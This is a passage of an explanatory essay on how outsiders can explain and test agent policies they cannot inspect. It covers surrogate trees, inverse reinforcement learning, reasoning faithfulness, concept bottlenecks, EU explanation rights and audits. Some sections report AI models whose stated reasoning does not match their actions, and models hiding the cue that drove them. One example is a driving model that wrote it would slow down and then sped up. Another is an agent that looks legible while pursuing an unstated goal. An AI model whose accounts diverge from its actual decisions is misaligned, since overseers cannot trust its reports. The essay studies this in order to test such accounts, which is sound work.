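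Bewley and Lawry grew a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 observations of a neural network that lands a spacecraft, without reading the network's weights. The network earned high rewards, but the tree revealed faults in its policy. The task is symmetrical, yet the network did better when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. It also tended to swing past upright when correcting a tilt to one side, but not to the other.

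They could do so because they had the rewards and a state made of eight numbers with plain meanings, such as height and speed. The tenant in the corridor sees neither, but could score each trip by the minutes it took and the number of slips. The tree would show how well the robot does by the tenant's standards, which may differ from those the robot was trained on. The values also cover only what the agent did. If the robot always turns right at a junction, the tree can learn that trips from there earn 6 on average, but not that turning left would have earned 5, unless something else travels down the left corridor.

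### Giving a language model the decision path

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a way to turn a surrogate tree into plain sentences, since few people want to read a tree with 450 leaves. For each action, the program takes the path through the tree that leads to it and writes out the tests along that path in words. It then gives these, a description of the task and a few worked examples to a language model, which writes the explanation.

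The researchers tested this mainly in a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They had written the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the right explanations. "Search" agents explored every room before clearing or treating anything, while "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them. GPT-4 explained an action and then used its own explanation to predict the agent's next one. For comparison, it did the same with a sample of recorded states and actions in place of the path, and with no information about the agent's behaviour. Each figure covers 20 cases:

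| Agent and situation | Decision path | Recorded behaviour | No behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, goal more than a step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search, goal reached with this action | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Rescue, goal more than a step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue, goal reached with this action | 40% | 75% | 65% |

The last row shows the drawback of using a single path. The path contains only the tests that led to the current action, so if that action clears the rubble, the path reveals little about what the engineer will do next.

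Some actions in the game fit both kinds of agent, as when an engineer walks east towards both rubble and an unexplored room. In these cases GPT-4 identified the Search agents' strategy 90% of the time when given the decision path and never without it. Without the path, its explanations described an agent that was trying to rescue people, which is what a reader of the task description would expect. Such explanations sound plausible even when they are wrong about the actual agent, because they describe what a sensible agent would do.

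In a study with 29 participants, people didn't reliably notice when an explanation was wrong. Explanations made from decision paths helped them predict the agent's next move about as well as a human expert's explanations did. But participants weren't significantly more likely to mark something as false or illogical when the explanation contained invented facts. Some realized that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of another agent.

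The method is meant for explainers who have only observed the policy's behaviour, but it builds the tree with an imitation procedure called DAgger. Like VIPER, DAgger needs the policy's choices in states that the unfinished tree reaches. Getting these choices requires querying the policy, so an explainer who has only a recording can't obtain them.

### Highlights and written summaries

Watching an agent for a few hours can give a general impression of it, but most of what it does will be routine. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a program that automatically selects a few short clips of moments when the choice of action matters most, such as when a robot reaches the top of a staircase. The program identifies these moments by a large gap between the Q-values of the available actions. People who watched the clips judged agents' abilities better than people who saw baseline summaries,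 and a version that also favours variety among the clips helped them further. An outsider can't use this method on a private policy because it requires the agent's Q-values, which the owner holds and which many policies don't have at all.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clips with a written summary. Its system, SySLLM, turns each step into text, such as "the agent is facing a locked door" and "pick up the key". A language model then reads the text of many runs and writes several summaries of the agent's habits. If the text is too long, the model summarizes parts of it and then summarizes those summaries. SySLLM picks one summary whose meaning is neither the closest to the average nor the furthest from it.

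To check SySLLM's summaries, graduate students who had worked with such agents watched two minutes of video for each agent and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM covered 84% of the students' points on average, and 84% of its points matched something a student had written, with partial matches counted as half. Every student rejected its claim that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in the squares beside it.

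In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to clips chosen by the more varied version of Amir and Amir's method. But participants did about equally well with either kind of summary when they had to identify which of three videos showed the summarized agent. One participant liked the text because the agent seemed to turn corners at random in the video, and "The summary explains why." The language model had no information about why the agent turned. It was given a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and a description of the task's objectives. A sentence such as "the agent opens the red door first, optimizing its reward" combines an observed habit with a purpose that the language model could have taken from that description.

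The log also contained information that an outsider would normally lack. One agent could see only a 3 by 3 patch of the grid, and the log described what that agent could see. SySLLM correctly wrote that the agent reacted only to nearby objects. The tenant, however, sees the whole corridor and doesn't know what information reaches the robot's policy.

### What a right turn leaves open

Better summaries can't remove a more basic limit, which is that different reasons can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the tenant knows that the left corridor saves 2 steps, that each step costs the robot 1 and that the robot chooses the turn with the higher expected reward. Let p be the probability of a slip on the left and c its cost. The robot turns right when

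p × c > 2

This is all that the right turn reveals about p and c, and many combinations satisfy it:

| Probability of a slip | Cost of a slip | Expected cost | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Right |
| 0.03 | 100 | 3 | Right |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | Right |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | Left |

A robot that slips often but receives a small penalty for each slip can behave like one that slips rarely but receives a large penalty. The difference matters to a manager deciding whether to dry the floor or pad the robot.

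Watching the robot at more junctions narrows the range for p × c, the expected cost of slipping. If the robot does take an equally slippery corridor when it saves 4 steps, the expected cost must be between 2 and 4. A tenant who can order deliveries can find the exact value by choosing addresses until the robot switches from one turn to the other. Either of the robots in the first two rows switches at a saving of 3 steps. The tenant then knows that p × c is 3, but still doesn't know p or c.

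To learn more, the tenant needs another source for either the slip probability or how bad the robot considers a slip. If other robots of the same kind slip on 30% of their trips down the left corridor, the tenant can infer from the single right turn that this robot treats a slip as worse than 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7, extra steps. Even this inference assumes that the robot learned the correct slip probability and weighs the risk of slipping against the number of steps.

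### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, the general form of this problem, tries to infer the reward function an agent is pursuing from its behaviour and a model of its world. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the mathematics in 2000, pointed out that the answer is never unique. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling all the rewards, or adding shaping bonuses that cancel out over a trip, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among rewards, such as preferring those that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Such a criterion selects one answer without showing that it is the agent's actual reward.

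Watching the agent in different environments helps reveal its reward. *General agents contain world models* cites a result that the reward can be fully determined only from the best policy in several environments. For the robot, this could mean watching it in buildings whose floors have different, known levels of slipperiness.

But inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Without that assumption, three very different robots would turn right at the junction:

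- One robot has the rewards used so far, so left is worth 5 and right is worth 6, and it picks the higher number.
- Another has the opposite rewards, so left is worth −5 and right is worth −6, and it always picks the lower number.
- A third has no preferences, and follows a fixed list of which way to turn at each junction.

If the list is complete, these robots behave identically in every situation, so no amount of watching or querying can tell them apart. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest account doesn't work in general, because the odd combinations of goal and decision rule are about as simple as the sensible one. The observer has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions.

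Part of that assumption is easy to defend for a trained agent, because reinforcement learning selects policies that collect reward. We can therefore disregard the backwards robot, but the robot with the list is a real possibility. For example, a network might learn to turn right at every junction because the left corridors were always shut during training. If the tenant then calculates how much weight the network gives to slipping, the resulting number will be meaningless.

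*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how little one policy reveals about the world, even to an observer who knows the reward and knows that the policy is optimal. For a world with n states and m actions, the paper proves that the policy provides exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about how the world responds to actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, provided that the observer starts with no reason to favour one action over another. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Fully describing such a world takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits leave nearly all of the description undetermined.

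### Asking the policy to pursue other goals

An explainer can learn much more from an agent that can pursue many goals than from one that pursues a single reward. *General agents contain world models* proves that if a policy does well enough on a suitable range of goals, an explainer can work out how the world responds to the agent's actions just by querying the policy. The explainer doesn't need to see the weights or the results of the actions.

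The trick is to offer the agent a choice between two outcomes that depend on the probability in question. Suppose the delivery robot accepted any goal. The explainer could set this one: "Go down the left corridor ten times. Either slip at most r times or slip more than r times, and show which you are attempting by your first move." A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. The explainer repeats the question with different values of r and notes where the answer changes. The table shows the chance of at most r slips for the two robots that the junction couldn't tell apart, each in its own building:

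| r | Slip probability 0.3 | First robot attempts | Slip probability 0.03 | Second robot attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | More than 0 | 74% | At most 0 |
| 1 | 15% | More than 1 | 97% | At most 1 |
| 2 | 38% | More than 2 | 99.7% | At most 2 |
| 3 | 65% | At most 3 | 99.98% | At most 3 |

The first robot switches at 3, which suggests a slip probability of about 3 in 10. The second attempts "at most" from the start, so its slip probability must be small. More trips give a more precise estimate. The penalty for a slip no longer affects the answer, because the goal has replaced the robot's usual reward.

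The theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. Let δ be the failure rate, which means that the agent achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let n be the depth of the goals, which is the largest number of steps the agent has to complete in order. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the error of the estimate is at most

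√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a slip probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate could be off by about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. At depth 11, it could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52. This range is too wide to show whether the slip probability is above 0.2, as it must be to justify turning right. At depth 101, the range is 0.23 to 0.37, all of it above 0.2.

The bound is less informative for rare events. At depth 101, the bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling down the stairs, an explainer would learn little more than that the fall was unlikely.

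The proof makes several assumptions about the world and the agent:

- The world has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other.
- The probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the true state and has at least two actions.
- Its policy involves no chance, accepts goals as input, and meets the failure rate on the goals the explainer uses.

The agent must accept goals, which excludes most agents in this field, including a delivery robot that takes only addresses. The goals must also involve several steps. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only its next step while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities.

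The method worked in a small experiment even when the agents fell short of these standards. The researchers trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

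In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the policy may involve chance and the agent's observations may leave the state uncertain. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two outcomes gets at least half the best possible result while revealing nothing about which is likelier. The bound is also looser, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 in the slip example at depth 101. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each offering only two sequences of steps, are enough for policies without chance, although the agent still has to perform well on a great many of them.

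The extension to uncertain states is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing it has. With no time limit, the agent in the proof can state its choice with its first move and then act at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to the agent's observations, an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

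### The world's probabilities and the agent's beliefs

The recovered probabilities are a world model, so an explainer can use them to simulate both turns at the junction. This is most useful when people have a capable agent but can't model its world themselves, unlike in a corridor, where testing the floor directly is easier.

None of this contradicts the proof by Yau and colleagues, because the queries don't recover an agent's intended outcomes and give the same result whatever those outcomes were.

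The queries also don't reveal what the agent believes. The theorem guarantees that the estimates are close to the truth because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. It doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it chooses an action. *General agents contain world models* states both limits and adds that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it. The agent's answers don't show which assumption is right.

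Suppose the robot trained during a wet month and learned a slip probability of 0.5, but the true probability is now 0.3. For ten trips, it would choose "more than 3" slips over "at most 3", although the true chances are 35% and 65%. It would switch to "at most" when the number reached 5, and the explainer would estimate the slip probability as 0.5. A competent robot in a building with wetter floors would give the same answers, so someone has to measure how often robots slip in the corridor to find out whether 0.5 is correct there or is only the robot's mistake.

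## Can statements by the agent or its owner replace access to the policy?

The tenant could ask for the robot's reasons instead of inferring them from its behaviour. A robot with a language model could state them at the junction, or the company that runs it could answer the tenant's letter. Either statement would leave the policy private. But the tenant can't check it, and an explanation about avoiding a wet floor would sound just as plausible if the robot had turned for some other reason.

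### What a person would have said

*Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built such a system for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They asked 60 people to play the game and explain each move aloud. After every move, the game paused for 10 seconds while software transcribed the explanation, which the player could then correct. The researchers collected more than 2,000 moves with explanations and used them to train a neural network. Given a description of the board, the frog's latest move and its remaining lives, the network wrote a sentence explaining the move, for example that the frog moved right to avoid cars.

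The network receives only the move from the policy, so its sentences, like the Connect 4 explanations, can't distinguish between agents that make the same move for different reasons. Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences rationales and acknowledge that the rationales need not reveal how the agent decided. They accept this in return for speed and language that non-experts can follow.

In the first study, 128 people rated rationales for five moves. They preferred the network's sentences to explanations picked at random from the players' recordings, but rated the best human explanations higher. Human players had chosen all five moves, so the ratings show that the sentences sounded right for the situation, but not that they correctly explained an agent's choices.

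The second study compared two versions of the network. The input to one was a 7 by 7 window around the frog, which is enough for a simple Q-learning agent to play well, and the input to the other was the whole board. The whole-board rationales gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, while the window rationales did so for 15. If a robot had made a mistake, 46 people would want the whole-board kind of rationale from it and 17 would want the window kind. People thus preferred rationales that could mention things outside the input of a Q-learning agent with the small window. Some participants judged a rationale by whether they would have given the same reasons themselves, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

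Language models can now write such sentences without human explanations collected for the purpose, but they have the same limitation when they are given only the scene and the action. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one to decide when a self-driving car should explain its actions. The model receives the passenger's latest request, a short description of the car's manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings within 50 metres. It is instructed to explain only if the car is going against the request for a clear safety reason, for example by slowing down when the passenger wanted to go faster. If a pedestrian is nearby, these inputs look the same whether the car brakes for the pedestrian or for a shadow.

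### Reasoning written before the action

Many newer agents write out their reasoning before they act. Some are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and text and produce movements. Since the same network writes the text and then chooses the action, the text could help cause the action, depending on how the network uses it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which is reasoning that improves the agent's performance. A network could drive better after writing a paragraph and still not act on what the paragraph states. Their formula shows how:

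π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here o is the observation, z is the written reasoning and a is the action. The network first writes z from o, then chooses a from both. Because the last term also includes o, the network can choose the action directly from the camera image without using its written reasoning.

A direct test for the delivery robot would be to let it write "the left floor is wet, so I will go right", then change the text to "the left floor is dry, so I will go left" without changing the image. If the robot still turns right, the text didn't control the turn. *GridDriver* (2026), a driving planner that produces a trajectory with a written explanation, includes similar interventions on language. These tests showed that language influenced the planned route, but also that the reasoning was not always consistent or grounded in what the car could see.

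Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training signal for a driving model, so they check whether the text hangs together instead. The model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then plans a series of positions for the car. The researchers test five links: whether the description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the planned positions fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. They trained a second network, Pinocchio, to detect broken links, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. The table shows results for about 20,000 driving scenarios in Germany, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of consistency:

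| Reward used after initial training | Trajectory error | Justification fits planned positions | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Even in the last row, nearly four in ten accounts had at least one broken link. Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels and Gemini also graded the results, so part of the improvement may be a closer fit to how Gemini grades. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on most of a sample of 100 accounts.

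Foutter and colleagues point out that consistent text can still be unfaithful, because a model may write a coherent account but compute the action in another way. They also argue that a faithful model must pass the consistency checks, but this holds only if each step follows sensibly from the one before. Suppose the robot mistakes a polished floor for a wet one, writes that the floor is wet, and turns right because of what it wrote. The text fails the first check because it doesn't fit the image, yet it states exactly why the robot turned. The checks measure whether an account is coherent and accurate about the scene, which matters for safety, but they don't measure whether the account caused the action.

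A further experiment changed the scene. The researchers used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. They then measured how often the reasoning responded appropriately, how often the planned positions did, and how often the two responded together for the same reason:

| Model | Reasoning responded | Positions responded | Both, for the same reason |
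|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for matching an expert's reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for accurate trajectories | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, an existing driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. In a set of 66 scenes, 7.6% is five scenes and 4.6% is about three, so the difference is about two scenes. The gap between the first two columns is more informative. The model trained with Pinocchio changed its planned positions appropriately in 21 scenes but its reasoning in only 12, so in at least nine scenes its plan changed in response to the hazard but its text did not. A passenger who read the text would not have learned why the car moved as it did. The reverse also happened when a cyclist appeared and one model wrote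 that it should slow down, then sped up. The models were not trained on generated images, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how well they drive on ordinary roads.

### Taking the reasoning away

An agent that can choose to do nothing is harder to explain, because someone may also want to know why it did not act. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a language-model assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of moments. They used Qwen3-8B, which can either write out its reasoning first or decide at once, so they could compare the two modes with the same weights.

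The researchers first let the model reason in full and recorded its decision. When they cut the reasoning off halfway and asked again, the decision changed in 27.7% of cases. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, it changed in 40.3%. The first result therefore does not by itself show that the model relied on the missing half, because interrupting its usual way of working changes many decisions, whatever the reasoning contained. Almost all the changes were towards speaking.

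The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, better measures the effect of the content. Half of the real reasoning kept the model closer to its original decision than filler did. Mendi and Bent call the effect modest but reliable. However, this difference measures only the effect of the first half of the reasoning, and the second half may matter more. Mendi and Bent also tried to predict the decision from the model's internal numbers. Until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, these predictions were little better than predictions from the conversation alone. By the end, they scored 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the model reaching its decision late in its reasoning rather than simply defending one it had already made. But by the end, the internal numbers also carry the text the model has just written, so the final score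 could partly come from a conclusion already stated in that text.

Asking for reasons also changed what the assistant did:

| Version | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Model trained to decide directly | 27.6% | 7.9% |

The model trained to decide directly was the best of the three overall, but it writes nothing that anyone could inspect. It performed much worse when it had to reason before deciding. An owner who runs the direct version can't explain its silence by switching on the reasoning and reading the result, because that reasoning would come from a policy that behaves differently.

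Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model to depend on its reasoning. They gave a 30% bonus for each correct decision that would have been different if the reasoning had stopped early. The bonus produced no clear gain. The original model's content effect was 12.6 points, and three training runs with the bonus gave 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3. Their explanation is that the model can get the bonus by depending on the presence of some text, whatever it states. The experiments used synthetic conversations, and these tests used only one fairly small model.

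Earlier work on question answering, which Mendi and Bent review, found models that followed a misleading cue in the question but didn't mention it in their reasoning. An engineer who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore find a mistake that the agent wrote down, but can't rule out the influence of a misleading cue just because the reasoning doesn't mention one.

### Making the action depend on the explanation

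Another approach is to build the network so that it has to use the explanation to choose its action. Engineers at the self-driving company Motional and researchers at MIT did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, published in *Nature* in September 2026. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) describes how they insert a module into the middle of a car's existing planning network. The module, trained on 130 million labelled driving scenes, turns the network's internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the network has to use these concepts to plan the car's path, and the car displays them as it drives.

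In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language, which are easy to understand but may be inaccurate. Tomov, an engineer at Motional and one of the paper's lead researchers, reports that the module changed driving performance by less than 1% compared with leading planners.

Two incidents from the tests show what the display added. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone and the safety driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. In the other, the car stopped whenever it came near a cyclist. The driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it wasn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had applied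 the brakes. The driver became more careful around cyclists as a result. In larger online studies based on drives in Las Vegas, the concepts also helped people without specialist training predict what the car would do.

The explanation that cited a stopped vehicle was faithful but false about the road, where there was no such vehicle. The concept did lead to the stop, but it doesn't explain why the network detected a vehicle, so an engineer who wants to fix the fault still has to look inside the network. Statements from the planner also cover only the planner, and in the cyclist case the cause of the stop was in a different part of the car. The driver could work this out only because the display didn't show the cyclist.

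The guarantee also applies only to the planner with the module in place. The researchers trained the module to reproduce the original planner's decisions, so a company could run the car on the original planner and use the wrapped one only to produce explanations. The concepts would then describe a surrogate for the planner that drives the car. A passenger who sees the display can't tell which planner is driving. The company could prove it to someone who is allowed to examine the system, but that access again depends on the owner.

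### Why owners keep policies private

A company may have spent a lot to train a policy, and a competitor with the weights could use it without paying for the training. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) name trade secrets and privacy as the two interests to weigh against releasing information about a model. They add security, because people who know how a system decides may be able to game it. If the delivery robot always gives way to anyone standing in the middle of the corridor, pranksters who read its policy would learn how to stop it.

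Explanations may also expose personal data. A policy trained on camera images from an apartment building may retain information about the people who live there, and some explanations work by showing training examples. Shen and colleagues describe a car that explains its reading of a road sign by displaying similar images from its training data. The images could help someone learn how to fool the car, and they would also show whatever else was in front of the camera.

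These are reasons to withhold the weights, the training data or certain explanations, but they don't justify withholding every explanation. For example, the company could tell the tenant that the robot avoids wet floors, since a competitor could already learn that by watching the robot in the corridor.

### What explanations and behaviour give away

An explanation that helps people predict a policy also gives them information about it. For example, "The robot would have gone left if the slip probability had been below 0.2" reveals one point at which the robot's behaviour changes. A competitor who collected enough such answers could train an imitation of the policy, much as researchers distil a network into a tree. More precise and faithful answers would make the imitation better, so the owner can protect the policy by giving vaguer answers, which explain less.

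Behaviour can disclose secrets even if the owner explains nothing. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, showed that a trained navigation policy can reveal the layout of the building it was trained in. They could query the policy but had no access to its weights or training map, and they reconstructed simplified floor plans from its choices with an average accuracy of 95.83%. Policies leak this way when they memorize their training environment. In one example, an agent learned to go around obstacles on a small grid. After the researchers removed all the obstacles, the agent kept to the same winding route, which still showed where they had been.

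This was close to a worst case, because Pan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the rewards, the possible positions and the general rules that floor plans follow. Without that knowledge, several layouts could explain the same choices. They also suggest that policies trained in many environments should leak less. Such policies have to respond to their current surroundings, so training a policy to generalize may improve secrecy as well as performance.

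An owner can also decide how much an agent's movements should reveal. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three ways behaviour can be easy to interpret. A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is predictable if the observer can tell how it will continue once it has begun. It is legible if it narrows down which goal the agent is pursuing.

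A robot with parcels for three apartments could start along a corridor that leads to all of them. If it instead takes a corridor that leads to only one, perhaps by a slightly longer route, the tenant knows at once where it is going. An owner who wants the robot to be understood could train it to choose such routes, while one who wants to hide which apartments get the most parcels would prefer the shared corridor. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding and revealing as the same problem with opposite goals, since both depend on what the observer will infer.

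Legible movement is no more trustworthy than a written statement. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent can behave exactly as expected for one goal while pursuing another that the observer hasn't thought of. For example, a robot that heads straight for the right apartment could be mapping the building on the way.

### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation even when the owner claims secrecy. In the leading case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor risk. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the agency cited trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025.

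The court interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions about them. It held that the company responsible must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The company might meet this duty by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula. The owner can produce such a counterfactual explanation by querying its own model, without showing the person the formula.

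The court also ruled that if a company believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in advance just because a trade secret is involved.

The word "actually" rules out plausible rationales of the kind that Ehsan and colleagues generate, because these describe reasons that a person might have had. An authority that has received the details could tell such a rationale from the actual reasons, but the customer could not.

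Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right when someone uses the system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in the Act, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, but not those for critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

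The duty falls on the organization that uses the system, which may have bought it from another company. A bank that rents a credit model over the internet has query access at best. It can describe how it used the score and test what would have changed it, but it can't examine the network. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the text in force.

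Both rights concern decisions about people. Neither entitles the tenant to know why the robot turned right, because the turn has no legal effect on anyone and does not significantly affect the tenant. If the same company let an agent decide which tenants could pay for deliveries on credit, a tenant it refused might well have a claim.

An explanation may also not be what a person needs. Shen and colleagues imagine someone who is sure a voice-based Covid test gave the wrong result. A list of the vocal features the program used would be little help, and an ordinary test would be more useful. In other cases, people need a justification of the decision under the relevant rules more than an account of how the program reached it.

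### Showing less than the whole policy

An owner who won't publish a policy can still disclose information that outsiders can check. Some of these disclosures include a reason for an action, while others only record it.

| What the owner provides | What it can establish | Reason or record |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection by a court or auditor | Which facts change the action, and which parts of the network matter | Reason, if the inspector runs the tests |
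| Decision log | What the policy received and what it did | Record |
| Proof that a committed policy produced the action | That the owner didn't substitute another policy | Record |

Inspection comes closest to open access. An auditor who has the robot's network can give it a picture of the same junction with a dry floor, search its internal numbers for a plan, and test whether a written statement of reasons affects the turn. The auditor can publish the findings without revealing the weights. The World Economic Forum's guidelines for governments buying AI systems, analysed by Shen and colleagues, suggest that a buyer can make independent audits a condition of the contract. Such audits are easier to arrange before the purchase than after an accident.

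The tenant has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the auditor needs enough access to examine the policy. An auditor who sees only the company's presentation, or only the text the agent writes about itself, can judge the policy hardly better than the tenant can. Even a good audit describes the policy only as it was on the day of the inspection, and the company may retrain it the following week.

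Logs help with that problem because they cover every day. A useful entry for the robot's turn would include the fully processed observation, the stored history, the version of the policy, the action, and whether the policy or a backup system produced the movement. In Motional's test with the cyclist, the last item alone would have corrected the driver's mistake. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, proposes a standard record for agents built on language models, called a Minimal Explanation Packet.

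A log does not by itself explain an agent's action. If it shows a wet floor and a right turn, it does not show that the robot would have turned left on a dry floor. If it contains the agent's written reasoning, it shows what the agent wrote but not whether the agent acted on it. A log is much more useful with query access, because an investigator can then replay the moment with one thing changed. Companies have to decide what to log before they know what people will ask. Shen and colleagues point out that this choice gets harder when many AI components interact quickly, as they do in a car. The robot's camera logs also contain images of the tenants, so a fuller record creates a new privacy problem.

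Cryptography offers some protection against owners who write logs to suit themselves. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the policy's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the owner can't later find different weights that match it. After a disputed turn, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that the committed weights produce the agent's action from a given observation, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof. Producing one takes far more computing than running the network, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

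The proof confirms only that this policy moves right when it receives this camera image. It doesn't show that the image is genuine, because the calculation would still be correct if the company fed in an altered one. It also doesn't explain why the policy moves right.

The company could go further and prove what the same policy does with other images that the tenant chooses. If it goes left when the floor is dry and right when only the lighting changes, the tenant has a tested reason for the turn and doesn't have to rely on the company's explanation. In effect, the tenant would have query access with a guarantee that the answers come from the real policy. Each answer would also help a competitor imitate the policy, so the company would probably want to limit the number of questions.

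## How can an explanation of an agent be tested?

Suppose a tenant wants to test the explanation that a company's robot turned right because the left floor was wet. To find out whether it is true, the tenant has to compare it with what the policy does. If the company answers only a few questions about the robot, the tenant should choose ones that could prove the explanation wrong. To find out whether the explanation helps people, someone has to give it to them and measure what they can then do. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. A printout of every calculation in the network would be true but help almost nobody. "It avoids wet floors" may help the tenant stay out of the robot's way even if the policy responds to the cleaner's yellow sign instead.

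### Choosing scenes that could prove it wrong

The wet-floor explanation implies that the robot would have turned left if the floor had been dry, and that repainting the walls would have made no difference. An intervention test makes such changes and runs the policy again, as Atrey and colleagues did when they moved the bricks in Breakout. The choice of scene matters more than the number of trials. Three explanations of the right turn have these implications:

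| Scene | Avoids wet floors | Avoids yellow signs | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left floor wet, with a sign | Right | Right | Right |
| Left floor wet, no sign | Right | Left | Right |
| Left floor dry, with a sign | Left | Right | Right |
| Left floor dry, no sign | Left | Left | Right |

Observing the agent on a wet floor without a sign and on a dry floor with one is enough to tell the three explanations apart. A thousand trips past a wet floor with a sign would not favour any of them.

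A failed prediction doesn't always refute an explanation. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) consider the claim that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. They suggest removing the iron from the scene and rejecting the claim if the agent still makes the pickaxe. But an agent might make one to mine iron it hasn't found yet. The tester has to work out what the explanation implies about the edited scene, and should call the result inconclusive if that is unclear.

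### Predicting what the agent will do

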